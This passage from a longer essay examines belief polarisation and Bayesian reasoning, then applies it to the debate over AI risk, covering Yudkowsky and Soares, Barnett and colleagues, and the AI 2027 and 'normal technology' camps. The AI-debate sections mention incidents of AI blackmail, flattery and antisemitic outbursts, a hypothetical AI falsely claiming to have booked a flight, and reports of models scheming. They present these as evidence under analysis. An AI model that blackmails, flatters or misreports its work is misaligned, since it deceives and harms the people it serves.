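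A commenter drew a similar distinction in an online exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had not been convinced of the book's thesis, and the commenter objected to listing the lack of conclusive evidence as a point against it. If you give a wild idea a 1% chance, hear a convoluted argument for it, and still give it about 1%, the commenter wrote, then the accurate explanation for why you don't believe it is "my prior is low". Saying that the evidence is unconvincing gives no reason to think the idea is false.

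The commenter's advice helps people avoid counting their prior twice. A doubter reasons in a circle if they find an argument unconvincing mainly because of its conclusion, then cite the poor quality of the arguments as a reason to doubt that conclusion.

Another commenter replied that a book by the foremost expert should contain the best arguments, so finding nothing convincing in it does count against the thesis. This can also be right, because if a true thesis would probably have produced a convincing book, an unconvincing one has a likelihood ratio below 1. The first commenter accepted this for claims that predict plentiful evidence, but not for claims whose evidence would be scarce even if they were true. Either way, the doubter needs a reason other than the book's conclusion for finding it unconvincing.

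### Judging evidence by how well it fits

An adult who steps on a bathroom scale and reads 20 kilograms will rightly doubt the scale, because an improbable result from a method that can go wrong is a sign that it has. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) say there is a general consensus that it can be rational to judge evidence partly by how well it fits what one already believes. They cite Koehler's paper on scientific judgement and *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias* (1999), by the political scientists Gerber and Green.

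Lord, Ross and Lepper took the same view of their own experiment. They thought it reasonable to be sceptical of a miraculous virgin birth or a herbal cure for cancer, and could defend their students' lopsided ratings on similar grounds. The students' "sin", they argued, was to then strengthen their beliefs with evidence they had already marked up or down because of those beliefs, and so count the prior twice.

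The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks even this defence allows too much. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), he considers someone with no opinion who consults two equally reliable authorities, one who affirms a claim and one who denies it. If this person forms a belief after the first conversation and then discounts whatever conflicts with it, they will side with whichever authority they saw first, whom they might have chosen because the office was nearer. Kelly argues that the order in which evidence arrives cannot make that much difference to what it is reasonable to believe.

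His objection applies to giving unwelcome evidence less weight, which the believer in the table does not do. She rates the opposing argument as probably unsound but still applies its full likelihood ratio, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter (3 × 1/3 equals 1/3 × 3). It would have mattered if she had counted her prior twice. Kelly's test can therefore separate harmless asymmetric ratings from harmful ones, but only if we know how the ratings affect the person's beliefs, which most experiments that record ratings don't show.

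### When Bayesian reasoners move apart

The believer and the doubter end where they began, so their example does not explain attitude polarisation, in which people move further apart. Jern and colleagues show that if two people disagree only about how probable a claim is, and agree on how probable each observation would be if the claim were true or false, any observation must move both of them in the same direction. The two can move apart only if they also disagree about something else that affects what the observation means.

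One of their examples is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. They reason equally well, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and becomes more confident that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and becomes less confident of it.

A medical example shows that mixed evidence can strengthen opposite beliefs. A patient has one of four diseases, two in class L and two in class Y. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. Two doctors accept these figures but have different expectations about the patient:

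| | L1 | L2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A's prior | 5% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Doctor B's prior | 40% | 25% | 5% | 30% |

Doctor A gives class Y a probability of 65%, and Doctor B gives class L a probability of 65%. They run the test twice. One result is L1 and the other is Y1, so at least one result is wrong. If the patient has L1 or Y1, the probability of this pair of results is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. For either of the other diseases, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

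Out of 10,000 such patients, Doctor A expects the pair in 370: 280 with Y1, 25 with Y2, 35 with L1 and 30 with L2. Of these, 305 have a class Y disease, so Doctor A's confidence in class Y rises from 65% to 82%. Doctor B's confidence in class L rises by the same amount.

Doctor A has treated the L1 result as probably false because of a prior belief, and has then become surer of that belief. Jern and colleagues argue that this is what Lord and colleagues condemned, and that it isn't always a mistake. On Doctor A's assumptions, the pair of results is more probable if the disease is in class Y, so Doctor A has become surer without counting anything twice. Doctor A also still allows that the L1 result may be right. Jern and colleagues warn that someone who discards the less likely result altogether will become overconfident.

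Jern and colleagues apply the same approach to the capital punishment experiment. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80% chance that capital punishment is a deterrent but only a 20% chance that most experts agree, and she believes that researchers with mistaken views tend to produce unreliable studies. When she reads one study on each side, she has reason to attribute the opposing one to the researchers' bias. With the probabilities they chose, her confidence in deterrence should rise to about 88%, while that of a student with the opposite beliefs should fall from 20% to about 12%.

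Nobody asked the 1979 students what they thought of expert opinion, and Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule this explanation out. The model also fails to fit one detail, since supporters who read the favourable study first reported moving slightly further towards deterrence after reading the unfavourable one. Background beliefs are so easy to supply after the event that they aren't a strong defence of anyone's reasoning, and a better test would measure or control them. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of beliefs about climate change, takes a step in this direction by fitting models of this kind to experimental data.

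Jern and colleagues tried to control those beliefs by giving 417 people recruited online a version of the medical problem, with a chart showing how common each disease was. The calculation implied that two conflicting test results should make some participants more certain of their first diagnosis, make others less certain, and leave the rest unchanged. In one version, the researchers told participants that the tests couldn't both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be right. In that version, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% of those who should not have changed. Of those who should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of those who should not have changed.

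These differences are in the predicted direction, but many participants got it wrong. Without the extra question, people who should have become more certain most often became less certain. People can evidently take conflicting results into account to some extent, but we can't assume from this experiment that any particular pair of opponents has moved apart for good reasons. There may also be less polarisation to explain than Jern and colleagues supposed, since later researchers seldom found it when they measured opinions directly.

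### Looking harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments

Neither the table nor the doctors can account for the extra time people spent on arguments they disagreed with, but Kelly's view can. He thinks people examine unwelcome evidence more closely because it surprises them, much as scientists investigate observations that don't fit an accepted theory and leave alone those that do.

He illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, who is confident that humans have no immortal soul and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and he stops there. In the other, the same suspicion makes him study the argument until he finds a word that Socrates has used in two senses. In both versions, Cebes would have been persuaded if he had started without an opinion. But in the second,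 he has a reason that anyone could check, and it would be just as good coming from someone who believed in an immortal soul.

Kelly extends this to explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. A person who believes in deterrence accepts it as the explanation and looks no further. A disbeliever looks for another explanation and may find one, perhaps a difference in income between the states. A fact supports a hypothesis less strongly once a person knows of a good rival explanation, so the disbeliever should now give the statistic less weight. If evidence includes the explanations a person has thought of, the disbeliever now has different evidence as a result of looking harder.

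Whether this kind of search misleads people depends on what they do when they find no flaw. Suppose the believer from the table can detect four out of five unsound arguments and never mistakes a sound one for unsound. She hears one argument on each side and checks only the opposing one.

- About three times in four, she finds a flaw. The opposing argument then counts for nothing, the unchecked argument for her own side keeps its likelihood ratio of 3, and she rises from 90% to 96%.
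- The rest of the time, she finds no flaw. The opposing argument has passed a test that most bad arguments fail, so its likelihood ratio is now 1/11, and she should drop to 71%.

These outcomes average 90% when weighted by how often they happen. So checking only the other side's arguments does not push her in either direction on average, as long as she makes the large drop whenever she fails to find a flaw. If she stays near 90% instead, her confidence will drift upwards over the years, even though every flaw she found was real.

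Kelly accepts that the habit biases the evidence people end up with. He compares it to relying on an acquaintance who tells you everything bad about Leopold and withholds everything good. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn what the acquaintance has been doing, and then you should adjust your opinion. Similarly, Kelly thinks that people who have never heard of this tendency can be reasonable in their one-sided conclusions, but that anyone who has heard of it, including his readers, should be less confident of beliefs that have probably benefited from it.

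### Dorst on ambiguous evidence

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, disagrees with Kelly about people who know what they are doing. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) starts from a feature of ordinary Bayesian reasoning that the last example illustrated. A person's confidence in a claim before considering new evidence must equal the average of the confidence levels they might have afterwards. Someone who expects to become more confident on average should be more confident already.

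Yet people can often tell which way their opinions will drift. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He had no view on whether there is a sound distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and other truths. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict which view he would come to hold at each. On the ordinary account, a drift that a person can foresee must be irrational, but Dorst thinks it can be rational when evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that it is reasonable to be unsure how to respond to it.

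He models this with a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, then shows a player called Haley some letters with gaps between them. The gaps can be filled to make an English word if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. Haley has seven seconds to find a word. Suppose that when there is one, she finds it half the time.

- A quarter of the time there is a word and she finds it. She should then be certain of heads.
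- Half of the time there is no word. She should drop to 1/3.
- A quarter of the time there is a word and she misses it. Dorst argues that she should rise to 2/3, because the letters look like part of a word and she has the knowledge to pick up on that.

Her average confidence in heads is then 7/12, or about 58%, although the coin is fair. An ordinary Bayesian in her place would have 1/3 confidence in heads whenever she found no word, which brings the average back to 50%. But in Dorst's model, Haley's confidence is never further from the truth than the Bayesian's, and it is closer when she has missed a word. She should therefore prefer to update as Dorst describes, even though doing so pushes her towards heads on average.

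One could object that if Haley responds differently when she has missed a word, she must be able to tell that she has missed one, and could use this to get the right answer. Dorst answers that people can be sensitive to something without being sure they have noticed it. Anyone who has stared at a puzzle and felt they were missing something obvious will find this plausible, but an ordinary Bayesian can still reject it.

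Dorst tested whether people drift in this way with 250 participants recruited online, according to MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* (2023). "Headsers" got a solvable puzzle when a coin had landed heads, and "Tailsers" got one when it had landed tails. Each participant saw evidence about four tosses. Among those given word puzzles, Headsers ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, and Tailsers with 36.3%. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

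The gap might have arisen because people react too little to weak evidence, and failing to find a word is weak evidence that there isn't one. To test this, Dorst gave other participants draws from an urn instead of puzzles. One urn held a black and a red marble, and the other held two red ones. Drawing a black marble proves that it came from the first urn, while drawing a red one raises the probability of the second urn to only 2/3. As in the puzzles, the evidence is strong in one direction and weak in the other, but here it is clear how to respond to it. Headsers and Tailsers still moved apart a little in this version, but much less than with the puzzles.

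These results suggest that an unsuccessful search affects people differently from other weak evidence, but they don't show that the participants responded reasonably. The Headsers' average is close to the 58% in Dorst's model, but the Tailsers went beyond the 42% it would give them. People may also be making an ordinary mistake when they learn from a failed search, which would produce much the same averages.

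Dorst thinks searching an argument for flaws has the same structure as the puzzle. A reader who finds a flaw knows how to interpret that, but a reader who finds none can't tell whether the argument is good or the flaw is well hidden. The believer who checks only the other side was supposed to drop to 71% when she found no flaw, but Dorst argues that she may reasonably be unsure how far to drop.

People are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own view, so they may expect to learn most by examining those arguments. Dorst simulated two groups that started with 50% confidence in a claim and always examined whichever of two studies they expected would make their beliefs most accurate. One group was better at spotting flaws in studies for the claim and the other in studies against it, and the groups' beliefs moved apart.

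Over a long series of puzzles, Haley could become almost certain that more than half of the coins had landed heads, and she could predict at the outset that this would happen. Dorst proves that Haley may still expect each step to make her more accurate about how the coins fell, provided that she forgets the letters of each puzzle but remembers how confident it left her. Readers of a long debate are in a similar position when they remember that an argument seemed weak but not why, and so can no longer go over their reasons with an opponent.

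Dorst concedes that someone choosing a policy for a whole lifetime would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally. This brings him closer to Kelly than their disagreement suggests. If Dorst is right, nobody made a mistake at any single step, but people who can see where the steps lead still have a reason to start examining both sides equally.

### Where the prior came from

None of these accounts explains how a person got their initial opinion, which may itself be the product of bias. Suppose someone in the world of the table starts out 60% confident in a claim and counts their prior twice each time they hear a balanced pair of arguments. Over four pairs, their confidence rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%. If they now stop making the mistake, they will rate the next argument for the claim at 0.64 and the next one against it at 0.17, exactly as the fair reader does. Those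 ratings are correct for someone who is 90% confident, but the arguments they heard gave them no good reason to become that confident.

Selective reading or a wish for the claim to be true could have the same effect. So the derivation can show that a single rating is unbiased without showing that the person who made it is unbiased. On Kelly's reading, Lord and colleagues thought that people who rate evidence by how well it fits their existing belief are open to criticism only if they held that belief more firmly than their evidence justified.

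Kelly suggests looking at the belief's history. Many people adopt a view early in life for reasons they would now call poor, and find better ones later. Holding the view may have shaped which reasons they found and which objections they learned to answer. Kelly thinks this should lower their confidence, even if they are weighing their present reasons fairly.

### Separating motive from prior

The same difficulty affects experiments on *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning aimed at a desired conclusion rather than at accuracy. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often can't show that a motive influenced people's reasoning. In one common design, researchers describe the same study method to everyone but vary whether the result suits the participant's political side. If people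 rate the method as worse when they dislike the result, the researchers conclude that politics distorted their reasoning.

But changing the result affects both whether participants want the conclusion to be true and whether they think it is. Two people might both give a claim a 90% chance of being true, one after years of disinterested reading and the other because the claim is comforting. Both may rate an argument for it at 0.64 and one against it at 0.17, and no rating scale could be used to tell these two people apart. Attributing the same statement to different political parties, another common design, has a similar problem, because people may honestly regard their own party as the more reliable source.

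Researchers can ask participants for their priors and adjust for them, but this is only a partial solution, because if a motive produced the prior, the adjustment removes some of the effect they were trying to measure. To isolate the motive, they would have to give people a reason to want a conclusion without giving them a reason to believe it.

Some patterns of belief change can't be justified by any prior. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. If one result supports a belief, at least one of the others must count against it, so a person who would take either of two opposite findings as support for their view is making a mistake. Ratings of a single argument can't reveal this. A researcher would have to ask in advance how each possible finding would change the person's belief.

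The experiment in which people judged their own arguments as someone else's also reduces the role of motive, since its logic problems had no political significance. Even without political loyalty, participants could have rejected their own arguments because of what they believed the right answer was, or because they wanted to have been right all along, a motive the experiment did not remove.

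## Why does the same evidence about AI seem to support both sides?

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they hold different background beliefs. In the AI debate, these are usually beliefs about how AI systems work or how quickly people adopt a new technology. These beliefs determine how much more likely someone thinks an observation would be if one side were right than if the other were.

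### One list of incidents, read two ways

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems. The list includes blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, flattery by ChatGPT, and antisemitism from xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". They think we would expect this behaviour if training gave AI systems "alien drives", but not if it were easy to make them nice. Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that Hitler was a real person and that everything else on the list is human behaviour too, so human drives explain it better than alien ones.

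Both comparisons can be correct, because each side has set alien drives against a different alternative. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and give an outburst like Grok's these made-up probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability of the outburst | Belief beforehand | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems have alien drives | 0.2 | 33% | 31% |
| AI systems have human drives | 0.4 | 33% | 62% |
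| It is easy to make AI systems nice | 0.05 | 33% | 8% |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a probability of 0.2 for the evidence if AIs have alien drives with 0.05 under an alternative, and get a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues compare 0.2 with 0.4 and get a ratio of 1/2, which counts against alien drives.

Whether the outburst makes AI look more dangerous also depends on whether one believes that a powerful AI with human drives would be dangerous. If only alien drives would be dangerous, the probability of danger falls from 33% to 31%. If human drives would be dangerous too, it rises from 67% to 92%. Barnett and colleagues lean towards the first assumption, since they argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. A reader who replied to their essay thought that even one superintelligent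 human would be a high risk, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's.

S.K. makes a similar argument in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply. S.K. writes that if AIs do have human drives, controlling them may be no easier than it would have been to stop the Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. also disputes how human the behaviour is. One version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals, and few humans share that drive. Grok's outburst followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. would therefore put a much lower figure than 0.4 in the second row of the table.

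### Where podcast guests part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the source of such disagreements in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many prominent people in AI. The first version of their study covered two debates, about existential risk and jobs. The current version adds a third, about AI companions and their effect on human relationships, and covers nearly 500 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

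They sorted the premises of each argument into five types: *factual* (what is or was the case), *forecast* (what will happen), *causal* (what brings about or prevents something), *evaluative* (what is good or bad), and *definitional* (what a term covers).

1. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They broke the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises, including premises that the guest had left unstated but needed for the argument to hold together. This gave 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances.
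2. Within each debate, the researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different person. The models judged whether the two conclusions really conflicted.
3. For each conflicting pair, the models found the premises that could not both be true. They then separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, did each task independently. A third, from OpenAI, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

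Many opposed speakers did not contradict each other. Their conclusions conflicted in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%) on existential risk, but in only 869 of 2,358 (37%) on jobs and 265 of 1,030 (26%) on companionship. On jobs, for example, an optimist who expects AI to create new kinds of work and a pessimist who expects hardship for the people it displaces could both be right.

To see where the conflicts came from, Truong and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the disagreements with its share of all premises. The table shows both shares, which would be equal if speakers were equally likely to disagree over any premise.

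| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Facts were the most common type of premise, but speakers clashed over them far less than expected from the baseline. They mostly accepted the same facts and disagreed about what causes what and what will happen next. They also clashed over values less than expected.

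Yann LeCun, an optimist about existential risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and that many good AIs could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that an existential failure leaves no chance to try again. If engineers found and repaired a safety fault, LeCun could take it as evidence that future faults can be repaired too, while Yampolskiy could answer that it came from a stage when repair was still possible.

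The employment debate depends on whether past automation is a guide to AI's effects. Seventeen speakers relied on the precedent that automating routine tasks moves people into higher-level work. Pessimists replied that this pattern won't repeat because AI automates thinking itself. How strong people find the same two centuries of economic history as evidence depends on whether they accept the precedent.

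The debate about AI companionship was a partial exception. About a third of its disagreements were evaluative, compared with a quarter of its premises, and people also differed over what counts as a genuine relationship. But this debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the higher share of evaluative disagreements could be due to chance.

Truong and colleagues' own earlier work reveals a weakness in the finding. Koçak, Puranam and another colleague had tested language models on short descriptions of conflicts and found that the models diagnosed the source almost as well as people did, but attributed too many conflicts to differences in causal belief. That error would produce an excess of causal disagreements, but it would not as easily explain the excess of forecasts, or why forecasts stood out in two debates but not in the third.

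The human checks covered the extraction of arguments, not the diagnosis of disagreements. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared them with summaries that the models had written. Values may also be easy to miss when the people talking take them for granted. Truong and colleagues answer that their method recovers unstated premises and that it classed 42.5% of evaluative premises as unstated, but this helps only if the models guessed those values correctly.

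Values can also matter a lot in a particular dispute even if they matter less on average. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are about values. One is whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for the people it hurts, which evidence about the number of jobs lost could not settle.

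### Two ideas of what intelligence is

Some of these causal beliefs may come from an older disagreement about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions with a range of views between them. *Realists* think intelligence is a single general capacity that animals, people and machines have to different degrees. *Pluralists* think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular kind of creature in a particular environment, and that no common scale can rank them. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. A pluralist would not rank this method above or below human navigation, because it works very well on open sand but would fail in a forest.

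Larger models trained on more data have improved smoothly on many tasks at once. A realist sees a general capacity growing and expects it to extend to tasks nobody has tested. A pluralist sees developers getting better at the tasks they chose to measure. Oldenburg and colleagues use *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, as their example of the realist reading, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, as their example of the pluralist one. Mitchell borrows a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon.

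The dispute over *emergent abilities* comes closer than this pair of texts to showing two sides reading the same result, since Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 appeared. Some researchers saw models suddenly become able to do arithmetic or multi-step reasoning once they reached a certain size. Others answered that the jump came from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 50% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

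Much of this dispute is an ordinary question of measurement, although Oldenburg and colleagues treat it as a clash between conceptions of intelligence. Anyone can score the steps separately and check whether the curve is smooth. A realist can accept a smooth curve and remain a realist, since a general capacity might grow smoothly.

Failures divide the two camps more deeply. The Microsoft researchers described GPT-4's trouble with planning as a missing component that engineers could supply. Pluralists tend to see such failures as signs that the system works in a fundamentally different way from a human mind. Each position therefore comes with a ready explanation for good and bad results:

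| | The system succeeds | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | General intelligence is growing | Engineers have more work to do |
| Pluralist | Developers have optimised for this test | The approach has a basic limit |

Someone who cites a whole row of this table as evidence for their position is making the roulette gambler's mistake, because success and failure can't both support it.

Oldenburg and colleagues infer researchers' conceptions of intelligence partly from how those researchers interpret results, then use the conceptions to explain the interpretations. Avoiding this circularity would require asking researchers about intelligence before showing them a new result. The scheme also leaves out some sceptics. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs powerful enough to resist human control in some circumstances, which is not a pluralist's worry, yet they still reject the case for doom.

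### What both camps expect

In July 2025, writers from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Carlini had brought the others together, and he wrote the first draft.

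Much depends on what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top human workers can do from a computer, only faster and more cheaply. The two camps share these expectations:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology. It will spread gradually, and automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck.
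- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on every benchmark (standard test) that the leading companies were reporting in 2025.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and the world of early 2029 will look much like that of 2025.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
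- If strong AGI is developed and deployed within about ten years, the result will not be normal at all.

They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more openness from AI companies. They disagree mostly about later events, or about the size of effects that both expect.

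| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Very little about whether AI can do the job |
| What follows if AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Progress runs into other limits, such as the need for real-world data |
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median estimates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 | Not soon; people will still outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
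| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Much later |
| Can people control superhuman AI without solving alignment? | No, they expect other controls to fail | Other controls will help to manage the effects |

Suppose that at the end of 2029 an AI system is asked to buy a ticket to Paris, gets lost on the website, and then claims to have bought one. If sceptics of *AI 2027* and its supporters had both given such failures a 60% probability, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the incident would not be evidence for either side. Sceptics will still be tempted to treat it as a refutation of *AI 2027*.

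But the writers agreed only that none of them would be "that surprised", which does not commit them to equal probabilities. The *AI 2027* camp might privately think continued failure 40% likely and the other camp 70%. An observer who began with 50% confidence in the *AI 2027* camp would then have reason to drop to 36% if the failures continued and rise to 67% if they stopped. If both camps think an event could happen, that is a reason not to treat it as decisive, but only their probabilities would show whether it is worthless as evidence. The same applies to the benchmarks, where the writers said only that saturation was possible.

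### Two observations from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People who expect AI to speed up AI research cite it as a sign that this has begun. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), sees no acceleration and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

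Both readings may be accurate. Suppose Claude's share corresponds to working time, Claude does its part instantly, and people do everything else at their old speed. Research would then take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain should be smaller, since Claude takes time and people have to supervise it. Such a speed-up would be hard to see in a few months of results. By the same arithmetic, a share of 90% would make research ten times as fast.

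How much the rise in the index should change an observer's mind depends on how probable it was if automated research will not lead to dramatic acceleration. Both camps had agreed that AI would take over parts of the research process while something else held it back, so neither should find the rise very surprising. Someone might give it a probability of 0.6 if dramatic acceleration is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise an undecided person's probability of dramatic acceleration from 50% to 60%. The absence of visible acceleration so far might have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95 in the same two cases, which would bring that person back to 56%. These figures are illustrative, but anyone who claims that either observation is much stronger evidence has to explain why the other camp should have found it so improbable.

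Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings, which adds to the uncertainty. If those models rate too many things as leading, a steep rise becomes more probable even without much real change, and the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1.

The two camps disagree about whether the remaining 74% resembles the part that Claude has already taken over. People who think it does expect the curve to keep rising, while those who think the easy work went first expect it to flatten. A reader of the joint statement asked whether it would count as normal technology if AI did 60% to 70% of AI research tasks while people still supplied the creative ideas. The statement does not answer this. Several years with the index stuck at 70% would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while *AI 2027* would gain support if the index came close to 100% and the pace of progress clearly jumped. Narayanan and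 Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

The other observation is that AI has improved quickly on tests while firms have been slow to adopt it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether AI systems can find their way around unfamiliar environments that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score on the standard set-up rose from about 0.5% at its release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22% over eight months.

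People on the concerned side can point to the test scores, and people on the sceptical side can point to gradual adoption by firms, but both observations are on the list of shared expectations. The joint statement names ARC-AGI-3 among the benchmarks that AI might soon master, and both camps expected adoption to be gradual before strong AGI. Together, the observations give almost no reason to favour either *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* over the other.

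The ARC-AGI-3 scores and the adoption figures are much more informative about other views. A sceptic who had predicted that current methods were about to stall would have thought those scores unlikely, and an enthusiast who expected firms to adopt AI as fast as its scores rose would have thought the adoption figures unlikely. The sceptical side includes people who doubt that capabilities will advance and people who doubt that advances will have rapid effects, so an argument that refutes one group may not apply to the other. People can also disagree about whether adoption is slow. A rise of four percentage points is a small change for the whole economy, but it means that the number of firms using AI grew by more than a fifth in less than a year.

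### Can anything refute the case for doom?

If both sides can fit so much of the evidence to their views, it may be unclear what could prove either of them wrong. A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's case isn't falsifiable in practice. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier and weaker systems, so that people can check it before it is too late. They agree that demanding an example of a murderous superintelligence would be unreasonable.

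Barnett and colleagues see everyday use as a check on how AI systems behave. Millions of people give these systems new tools and situations every day, yet as of late 2025, when Barnett and colleagues were writing, people had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly and many different goals could lead an AI to act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

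The cookies are nondiagnostic evidence, because a poisoner and a kind colleague would both bring them. They don't change the probability of poisoning, which was already almost zero because we know a great deal about colleagues and very few are poisoners. Friendly behaviour from an AI would likewise leave people with their prior estimate of the danger. But nobody has a record of superintelligent AIs to base that estimate on, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares need their theoretical arguments. Someone who finds those arguments worthless will start near zero, someone who finds them strong will start high, and the friendly behaviour will change neither estimate.

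S.K. offers a different reason for discounting the absence of plots, arguing that no existing model could survive without people or take control from them, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If that is right, today's systems would probably not try, whether or not their successors will be dangerous. But supporters of the theory who would dismiss an absence of scheming as uninformative cannot also treat each report of scheming by a current model as important support.

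Other readers of the essay objected to the demand for empirical evidence. One argued that the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in an experiment, critics dismiss the set-up as a toy. This reader added that arguments from logic and structure can be valid without an experiment. That is true, but every long argument has steps that may be wrong, and the errors are harder to find without observations along the way. Sceptical forecasters also distrust long theoretical arguments about AI.

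Calling a view "unfalsifiable" also implicitly compares it with another view. If two views make the same predictions for the next five years, neither can be tested against the other in that time, and it would be odd to criticize only one of them as unfalsifiable. Someone who predicted powerful AI systems in the early 2000s, when most people did not, made a prediction that could test their view against the majority's, though not against the view of someone who also expected powerful AI but thinks it will be harmless.

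This doesn't excuse a view that fits anything. Suppose a bold view gives an event a probability of 90% and a vague one gives it 50%. If the event happens, the odds shift towards the bold view by a factor of 1.8. If it doesn't, they shift towards the vague view by a factor of 5. The vague view loses credibility each time a bold rival is right, but only if its supporters stated the 50% beforehand. Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares stated no such probabilities beforehand. They say the two didn't foresee language models or expect such capable systems to be so easy to make friendly, then called each surprise compatible with their theory. This complaint is about how the two defended their claim, and readers can check it against what they wrote at the time.

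*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be refuted if people built a superintelligence with methods like today's and lived on unharmed, but nobody can run this test safely. A claim that can't be tested safely may be true, but high confidence in it needs especially good support. Calling the book's thesis unproven is a milder criticism than calling it unfalsifiable, and easier to defend. A reviewer for Lawfare found it unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

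### The same charge against sceptics

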